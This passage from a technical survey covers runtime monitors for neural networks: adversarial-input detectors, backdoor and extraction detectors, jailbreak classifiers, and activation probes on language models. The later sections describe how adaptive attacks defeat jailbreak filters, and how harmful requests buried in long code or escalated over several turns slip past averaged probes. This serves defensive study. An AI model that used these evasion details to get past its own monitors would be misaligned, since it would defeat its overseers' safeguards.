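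Ma and colleagues expect high values for attacked images because real photographs vary in relatively few ways and so occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. An attack can alter every pixel separately, which tends to push the image out of that part and into a region where its neighbours lie in many directions.

Ma and colleagues' detector compares an image with 100 normal ones and computes an estimate at every layer of the network. A simple classifier then combines these estimates into one score. Training this classifier requires attacked images. It also uses images with random noise as large as the attack's changes, labelled as harmless so that the detector does not learn to reject noise. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the detector was trained on the one-step attack only.

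| Attack | Kernel density | Dropout uncertainty | LID | LID, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Many steps, fixed number | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Optimised for a small change | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The LID detector transferred well from the simplest attack to the others, but the dropout detector did not always do so. After training on the one-step attack, the dropout detector had an AUROC of 0.03 on the attack with a fixed number of steps, so it nearly always rated normal images as more likely to be adversarial than attacked ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that this attack pushes images so far into the wrong class that the network is more certain about them than about normal images.

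### Predictions that do not survive small changes

Many attacks search for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction, so the attacked image is often close to the boundary between two classes. Several detectors therefore make another small change to the image and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, simplifies the image. One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to black or white removes the change, since both values become 0. The detector runs the classifier on the original $x$ and on each squeezed version, and its score is the largest difference between the softmax outputs $g$:

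$$s(x) = \max_k \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed},k}) \rVert_1$$

Suppose the road classifier gives pedestrian, cyclist and car values of 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. If squeezing changes them to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the score is 0.76 + 0.74 + 0.02 = 1.52 out of a possible 2. Developers set the threshold using only normal images, so that about 5% of those images score above it.

The best combinations of squeezers caught an average of 98% of successful static attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Rates for individual attacks varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from one optimised attack but only 21% from the simple one-step attack. The squeezers also complement each other. For example, median smoothing often removes large changes to a few pixels, while reducing the colours does little against them.

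VisionGuard, the detector of Kantaros and colleagues, needs only one extra run of the classifier. It applies light JPEG compression to the image and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the softmax output changes. The divergence is zero for identical outputs and depends on their order, so VisionGuard computes it in both directions and uses the smaller value as its score. With two classes, if the probabilities change from 90/10 to 20/80, the two divergences are 1.15 and 1.36, so the score is 1.15. A change from 90/10 to 85/15 gives a score of only about 0.01.

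With one compression setting, AUROC on ImageNet ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1.00, depending on the attack. On handwritten digits, one-step attacks reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.76. The check took 0.08 seconds per ImageNet image, which is just fast enough for a camera delivering ten frames a second. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur and Kantaros, 2023) extends the method to video by taking a majority vote over several frames. If each frame's result were independent and 80% accurate, a vote over five frames would be 94% accurate. The real gain is probably smaller because successive frames look alike. Voting also delays detection until enough frames have arrived.

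Other detectors change the network. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, create slightly damaged copies of it, called mutants, and keep those with at least 90% of the original accuracy. An input's label change rate is the share of mutants that disagree with the original network $f$:

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

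where $F$ is the set of mutants. In one CIFAR-10 test, the average rate was 7% for normal images and between 28% and 56% for images from five attacks. The detector runs mutants one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It caught 90.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 86 mutants. At 20 milliseconds per run, that would take 1.7 seconds.

A fourth method replaces trial changes with a proof. The robustness radius of an input is the largest distance within which no change alters the prediction:

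$$\mathcal{R}(f, x) = \max\{\eta \mid \lVert y - x \rVert \leq \eta \Rightarrow f(y) = f(x)\}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, reject an input if its robustness radius, the distance within which the network's prediction stays the same, is too small. They find the radius by binary search, using a verification program at each step to check whether the prediction holds within a given distance. Exact verification took 11 seconds per step for a network of about 100 neurons, so an image that needed eight steps would take about a minute and a half. A faster program that can only prove a lower bound on the radius took under a second per step.

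On a larger digit classifier, a threshold on this lower bound rejected 95% to 100% of the images from each attack, 75% of ordinary misclassified images and 3% of correctly classified ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 74% accuracy, images from the one-step attack had almost the same radii as normal ones. Schotschneider and colleagues list the method as input monitoring, although the radius depends on the network as much as on the image.

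These checks flag fragile predictions, whatever the cause. In the CIFAR-10 mutation test, ordinary misclassified images had an average label change rate of 40%, well within the range for attacked images. This is useful for a monitor meant to catch every error, but it makes an alarm weak evidence of an attack. The checks also depend on attacked inputs staying close to a decision boundary, as they did in the tests.

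### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Many early detectors failed once attackers took them into account. Carlini and Wagner reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that they could bypass all ten detection methods they examined. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later work found their approach vulnerable. Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers largely to future research, and Kantaros and colleagues treat attackers who know the detector as out of scope, apart from some preliminary tests.

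Kantaros and colleagues also argue that sophisticated attacks are too slow for real-time use, since one of them took more than 16 seconds per ImageNet image. The argument is reasonable for attackers who must alter a live video stream, but an attacker who uses a road sign can prepare it in advance.

A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks applies only to those attacks. To support a security claim, evaluators need to give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, let the attack target it, and report the worst result from all the attacks they tried. Even then, an attack may fail only because it was weak. Ma and colleagues tested a detector with an adaptive attack, which failed on at least 95% of images. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a stronger evaluation had overcome the detector.

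### Tramèr's reduction

Evaluators can also check whether a claim is plausible before anyone finds a stronger attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good enough detector would yield a robust classifier, which is something researchers have struggled to build for years. The proof starts from a classifier with an option to reject. It is robust on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, at distance $\varepsilon$, if two premises hold:

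- It accepts the unaltered $x$ and labels it $y$.
- For every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either answers $y$ or rejects.

The first premise rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr uses a detector that meets the premises to build a classifier that never rejects. Suppose an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

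The answer is always correct, for the following reasons:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ itself, the second premise makes the label correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.
3. Any image $x'$ that the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$.
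4. The detector accepted $x'$, so by the second premise its label is $y$.

For example, take a one-pixel image with brightness 100 and let $\varepsilon$ be 8. Suppose an attacker changes the brightness to 104 and the detector rejects it. The search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original, so any value the detector accepts has the right label. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

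Averaged over all images, the new classifier's error rate under attacks of size $\varepsilon/2$ is no higher than the detector's under attacks of size $\varepsilon$. But the search is too slow to be practical. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can change by at most two levels in either direction, there are $5^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ if the detector rejects every input that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$. This is the same as rejecting inputs with a robustness radius below $\varepsilon/2$, so the method of Liu and colleagues is limited by the robustness of the classifier it protects.

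Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published detectors. Some of the papers gave only error rates. For these, Tramèr calculated a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy (the share of images on which the detector is robust) by subtracting the rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. The table compares some of the claims with the best classifiers available at the time. The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ perturbation bounds use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

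| Detector | Dataset | Bound $\varepsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits | 0.5 ($L_\infty$) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | at least 67% | 54% |

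For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers reported such a breakthrough. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), by Raghuram and colleagues, made a claim that was impossible as stated. It reports that its detector did well against adaptive attacks that changed digits by up to 8.9 in $L_2$ distance, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. With changes that large, the same image may be either a genuine 3 or an altered 8, so no detector can judge both cases correctly.

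The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible, or that any particular detector fails. A surprising claim about a detector could be true, but it would imply a breakthrough in classification too. The theorem also does not prove that detection is as hard as classification at the same distance, since a detector may cover changes twice as large. Proven guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

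The theorem's main weakness in practice is that the reduction produces a slow classifier, and slow robust classifiers may be much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. On CIFAR-10, existing methods already classify every attacked training image correctly but do much worse on new ones. The reduction needs no extra data, so if a detector's implausible claim were true, the detector would also be implausibly efficient with data. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, but Tramèr presents it as evidence, not as part of the proof.

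### Backdoor triggers and extraction queries

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey it, so the theorem does not extend to stickers on road signs.

Backdoor triggers are often patches too, but a monitor can detect them because they usually still work when the image is blended with others. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with several unrelated clean images and runs the classifier on each blend. Blending a clean image of a cyclist with a car or a tree makes the predictions uncertain, but if the image contains a trigger, the classifier usually keeps predicting the attacker's class with confidence. STRIP averages the entropy of these predictions and rejects images with a low average. An uncertain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25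 has an entropy of 1.56 bits, while a confident one of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has 0.16 bits.

STRIP reverses the logic of feature squeezing by treating a prediction as suspicious when it is too stable. In tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, it missed fewer than 1% of the images with triggers at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images. It needs only a few clean images, with no poisoned examples or access to the training data. However, it relies on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture, which is not true of every backdoor.

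Detectors look for model extraction in the series of queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) records each client's queries and measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier one with the same predicted class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Extraction attacks tend to mix natural inputs with artificial ones made to probe the model, which distorts the distribution. The monitor scores the distances with a standard normality test and raises an alarm when the fit becomes too poor.

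PRADA detected all the extraction attacks known at the time, with no false alarms on the harmless query streams in the tests. Those streams may have been easier to classify than real traffic. For example, a legitimate client who submits successive video frames would produce very small distances between queries and might look abnormal. The monitor must also store queries and link them to the client who sent them, which uses memory and reduces privacy.

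### Classifiers for harmful requests

A language model's operator usually cares more about what the user is trying to do than about small changes to an input. Someone trying to obtain forbidden instructions can reword a request freely, so there is no natural bound $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. The common defense is a pair of classifiers, one that checks the request before the model answers and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The second can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

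Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an input classifier and an output classifier on synthetic text. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each kind. They then varied the examples by translating and rewording them. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% succeeded against the model with classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

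Anthropic, the company behind the research, also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. In over 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic put a more permissive version online for a public challenge in February 2025, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

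The company's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A first stage, which needs little computation, uses the language model's own activations to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier. On real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of conversations, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 additional refusals per million for the 2025 system. It needed about one fortieth of the computation required to run the more demanding classifier on every exchange.

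Adaptive attacks have also defeated other defenses for language models, as they did the image detectors. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including filters that screen the input. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. A figure such as 4.4% on a fixed list of prompts is therefore useful for comparing versions of a classifier, but a determined attacker may succeed more often.

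## Monitoring of internal activations

Anthropic's 2026 system can screen every conversation with little extra computation because it reuses activations that the language model has already produced. Earlier monitors for image classifiers also reused the activations of the model they monitored.

The activations contain information that the output lacks. Suppose the road classifier gives both a pedestrian and a person on a scooter a softmax value of 0.95 for pedestrian. An output monitor treats the two predictions alike. But the scooter rider may have produced a combination of hidden-layer activations that no pedestrian in the training data did. However, developers need access to the network's internals to monitor activations, and they must rebuild the monitor whenever they retrain the network.

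These monitors all observe a model's internal activations, but they address different threats. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists activation monitors for new classes, corrupted memory and objects that a laser-based detector missed. In language models, developers use activations to detect requests for help with hacking, even though the model might answer them correctly. Even a single method can be hard to assign to a threat. The same survey lists the on/off patterns described next as a way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but their inventors tested them on misclassified images from familiar datasets.

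### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each activation to one bit. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the finished network again.
2. For each correctly classified image, write 1 for every unit in a late layer whose activation is above zero, and 0 for the others.
3. Store these patterns separately for each class.
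4. At runtime, compare the new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class, and raise an alarm if none is close enough.

The monitor measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose the stored patterns for "pedestrian" are 1010 and 1011, and the monitor tolerates one flipped bit. It accepts 1001, which differs from 1011 only in the third position. It rejects 0101, which differs from 1011 in three positions and from 1010 in all four.

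The tolerance greatly increases the number of acceptable patterns. With 40 units, every stored pattern has 40 neighbours at a distance of one and 780 at a distance of two. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that branches on one bit at a time. If 1010 and 1011 are both acceptable, the diagram can accept either after reading the first three bits, 101. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains.

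Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units that most affect the score of the predicted class. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, later researchers dropped the diagrams and used a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel.

The original experiment on handwritten digits monitored a layer of 40 units in a classifier with an error rate of 1.19%. For every 10,000 images, the published rates work out as follows:

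| Flipped bits tolerated | Alarms | Wrong predictions among them | Share of all 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that, at a tolerance of two, the monitor rarely raises an alarm and 31.66% of its alarms are correct. But it also misses five out of six errors. They did not compare it with softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found to be very good at detecting errors in digit classification.

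The trade-off was better on German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the layer's 84 units. Raising the tolerance from zero to three reduced alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58% and increased the share of alarms that flagged actual errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. The monitor still caught about three quarters of the errors it had caught at zero tolerance.

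Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because any pattern it reports as unseen is absent from the stored set. An alarm does not guarantee that the prediction is wrong, however, and with no tolerance, 89% of the alarms on digits concerned correct predictions.

One bit per unit also discards a lot of information, since activations of 0.1 and 9 both become 1. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits to record which interval a value falls in. Two bits distinguish four intervals, but the Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the values are. If the intervals are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, two almost equal values can differ in both bits when they fall in the two middle intervals.

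### Activation boxes

A monitor can instead keep the range of each activation. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, designed such a monitor to detect novelty. For each class, they collect the activations of the correctly classified training images and record the smallest value $m_i$ and the largest value $M_i$ of every unit $i$ in a layer. The monitor accepts a prediction of that class if

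$$m_i \leq h_i(x) \leq M_i \quad \text{for every unit } i$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for the new image. With two units these limits form a rectangle, and with more units they form a box in a higher dimension.

A box may include large regions that contain no training images. Suppose four training images of pedestrians have activations of (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8). The box runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in both directions, so the monitor accepts an unknown animal at (0.9, 0.1), in an empty corner. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the training images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. In this example, one box covers 0.1 to 0.2 in both directions and the other covers 0.8 to 0.9, so the monitor rejects the animal. But it would also reject an ordinary pedestrian at (0.5, 0.5), which the single box would have accepted.

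Henzinger and colleagues tested the method by training classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and treating the rest as novel. They used digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. Checking 10,000 digit images took about two seconds with boxes on four layers, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns on one layer. The patterns also exhausted eight gigabytes of memory on a layer of 84 units. More precise shapes, which also limit how pairs of units vary together, took 121 seconds on one layer. Boxes on four layers detected more novel digits and raised fewer false alarms than these shapes did.

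When Henzinger and colleagues also included the known classes' test images in the boxes, false alarms disappeared, and detection of novel classes often barely changed. The false alarms had to disappear, because a box monitor cannot reject a correctly classified image that it has already recorded. The detection result is more informative because it suggests that the boxes could grow to cover more familiar images without taking in many novel ones. Developers can also enlarge every box by a chosen percentage to reduce false alarms. But adding images can only enlarge a box, so a single extreme or mislabelled training image may enlarge it permanently.

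The box monitor performed much worse in a later benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021). On a small classifier, it caught 84% to 91% of novel images but also rejected 61% to 79% of familiar ones. When the novel images were CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy snow or fog added, it rejected every image, novel or familiar.

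Ferreira and colleagues first reduced the activations to two dimensions, whereas the original boxes cover every unit in a layer, so these figures are not a direct replication. Their familiar images were unaltered in every test, so the false-alarm rate on them should not depend on what was done to the other images. Yet on CIFAR-10 that rate ranged from 72% to 100%, presumably because the monitor's settings differed between tests. The benchmark still shows that the method can fail badly on a new network without careful tuning.

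*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) extends the method by also recording activations from images that the network misclassified. The monitor can then raise an alarm for an image with familiar activations if they resemble those of past errors. The evidence conflicts when the activations lie both in a box built from correctly classified images and in one built from misclassified images.

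The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes how developers can also use a box in a formal proof, by proving that no activations inside it lead to a dangerous output. This proof is much easier than one about the whole network because it covers only the layers after the box and doesn't involve the pixels. It assumes that the activations are inside the box, so the monitor checks this at runtime.

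### Allowing a few unusual values

A box monitor raises an alarm if even one unit is out of range. The same tutorial describes a more tolerant monitor by Hashemi and colleagues. This monitor computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each unit's activations and counts the units outside $\mu_i \pm \kappa\sigma_i$, where $\kappa$ sets the width of the range. It raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a limit $\alpha$.

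The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how many out-of-range units the limit allows. If activations follow a bell curve and $\kappa$ is 2, each unit is out of range for about 4.6% of normal images. With 40 independent units, at least one is out of range for about 84% of normal images, but more than five are out of range for only 0.9%.

If activations follow a bell curve, 99.7% of values fall within three standard deviations of the mean. Real activations may not follow one, so the tutorial recommends the more cautious bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees only 89% but holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Counting also ignores how units vary together, which Mahalanobis distance takes into account.

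### Agreement between layers

Dissector checks whether a network's layers support its final prediction. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) cites it as "crossing-layer dissection". Developers train a small classifier on the activations of each of several layers. The monitor measures how strongly each classifier favours the class the full network predicted, giving later layers more weight.

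One way to measure a layer's support is to divide the probability of the predicted class by the sum of that probability and the highest probability of any other class. Suppose the network predicts "pedestrian", and the monitor gives three layers weights of 1, 2 and 3:

| Image | Early layer: pedestrian, best rival | Middle layer: pedestrian, best rival | Late layer: pedestrian, best rival | Weighted support |
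|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Scooter rider | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.54 |

The late layer supports the predictions for the ordinary pedestrian and the scooter rider equally, but the earlier layers support a different class for the scooter rider. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the prediction for the pedestrian and reject the one for the scooter rider.

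Disagreement can be harmless, because early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and a hard image may become recognisable only near the end of the network. The small classifiers may also learn the same labelling errors as the network, in which case they will agree with it on a wrong answer.

### Which layer to monitor

Most of these methods work on any hidden layer, and the 2023 tutorial notes that their descriptions generally do not specify which one to use. The usual choice is a layer close to the output, on the assumption that its activations are similar within a class and different between classes. This assumption is weakest when the network was trained on only a few classes, because its last layers may then lack the features needed to detect an unknown class.

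Henzinger and colleagues obtained results that fit this explanation. They monitored every combination of the last three hidden layers of a digit classifier. Monitoring the last layer alone was enough when the classifier had been trained on many of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, no single layer did as well as a combination. Adding layers increased the number of alarms, and most of the extra alarms were correct.

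Earlier layers can also be better for detecting a model's mistakes. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues that checks whether a laser-based detector has missed any objects. The monitor detected more of these errors when it used activations from earlier layers than when it used only those from the final layers.

Developers can use labelled data to compare how well monitoring each layer detects a threat, but the best layer for one threat may be a poor choice for another. Monitoring every layer avoids having to choose, but the false alarms add up, as they do when a detector checks several properties of an image.

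### Content and style in a runway network

Engineers cannot easily tell what an out-of-range value for unit 212 means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, from Stanford University, tries to base a monitor on features that people can recognise. Its network finds the four corners of a runway in an image taken during an approach. The network divides the image into 256 square patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers.

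The researchers assume that each list $z$ is approximately a sum of a few directions:

$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512} d_{512}$$

The directions $d_j$ are called atoms, and at most eight of the weights $x_j$ may be nonzero. A dictionary-learning algorithm finds 512 atoms that reproduce the network's lists accurately within this limit. Engineers can find out what an atom represents by looking at the patches where its weight is greatest. Some atoms respond to runway markings or the edges of the tarmac, and others to the texture of a particular simulator.

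To separate the two kinds automatically, the researchers compute how often each atom is active in each of their four image sources, a flight simulator and three collections of satellite imagery. They then divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. An atom active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches has a ratio of 0.07, while one active in 30%, 2%, 4% and 4% has a ratio of 1.16. They label atoms below the median ratio "content" and those above it "style", so half the atoms count as content regardless of how good the network is.

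Content atoms accounted for about 82% of the total reliance of the network's final stage. The researchers regard this as evidence that the network has learned the task rather than the quirks of its training images. But the share was nearly the same, 80%, in a version trained without pre-training, whose average error on test images was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The share evidently does not explain why one network is more accurate than the other.

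The monitor combines the patches that matter most to the prediction into one summary and checks which atoms are active in it. With $a_j = 1$ for an active atom and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the image is in scope is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Bigr), \qquad b \leq 0, \quad \beta_j \geq 0$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The limits on $b$ and $\beta_j$ mean that the monitor leans towards rejection by default and an active atom can only make it more willing to accept. If $b$ is −3 and three runway atoms have weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, the probability is 0.67 when all three are active and 0.18 when only the first is.

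During training, a penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. One version of the monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. This is a good result for such a small and readable model, but the dataset was artificial and the task was easy. The in-scope images were crops that contained the runway, and the out-of-scope images were crops from the same collection with all four corners of the runway outside the frame, so the monitor had to detect whether the runway was there. It was also trained on both kinds of image, so the experiment did not test how it would respond to fog, an obstructed runway or any other problem missing from its training.

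The paper defines "out-of-model-scope" by missing features rather than wrong predictions, so the AUROC of 0.96 does not measure how well the monitor detects errors. For example, an image may activate all the right atoms while the network places a corner 20 pixels from its true position.

### Linear probes on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies these activations by learned weights to give each token a score, then averages the scores over the text:

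$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

Here $h_j$ contains the activations for token $j$, and $w$ contains the probe's weights. The probe flags the text if $s(x)$ is above a threshold. Training fits $w$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and leaves the language model unchanged. Running the probe takes very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

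Probes need labelled examples, unlike patterns and boxes, which learn only from normal data. Developers must decide in advance what to look for, and a probe trained to detect hacking requests may not flag a dangerous request about chemistry.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. An operator may want to check these conversations more carefully even if they involve no misuse or errors. The researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80 by testing candidate layers on held-out data. All the training conversations were synthetic.

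On six other datasets, including medical records and real users' messages, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had prompted or trained for the task, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. However, GPT-4o had labelled the training and test conversations, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

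The result is also less impressive at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested should be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user.

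Individual words could make the probe misclassify prompts. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also fail to flag prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved its performance considerably. With more examples, it outperformed the best prompted language model on the datasets where the researchers tried this.

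### Transfer to long inputs

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can fail when a short harmful request is part of a long text. Suppose harmful tokens score 6, harmless ones score −2, and the threshold is 0. Ten harmful tokens among ten harmless ones average 2, so the probe flags the text. The same ten among 1,000 harmless tokens average about −1.9, so the probe misses them.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this failure when they trained probes on activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained nearly all of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. To test the probes on long prompts, they added harmful requests to large amounts of program code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become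 harmful over several turns.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
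| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Using the highest moving average solves the dilution problem but makes the probe too sensitive, because a false alarm can occur at any point in a text that may be a million tokens long. This probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still averages over the whole text. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. In the example above, a window containing the ten harmful tokens scores 6 no matter how long the rest of the text is.

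Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Each probe still missed more than a quarter of gradual attacks. A probe's accuracy on one kind of input is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even when the topic and the language model are the same.

Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining a probe with a prompted language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

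*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe used as the first stage of Anthropic's system. The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless sentences, and training the probe to flag every token in such an exchange would teach it to flag those sentences too. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over a short window of tokens and concentrate the training on the highest-scoring windows.

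The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two detect partly different signals, so the combination can be more robust than either alone. The complete system needed about an eighth as much computation as an earlier two-stage version without probes.

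## Whether a monitor should catch unfamiliar inputs or model errors

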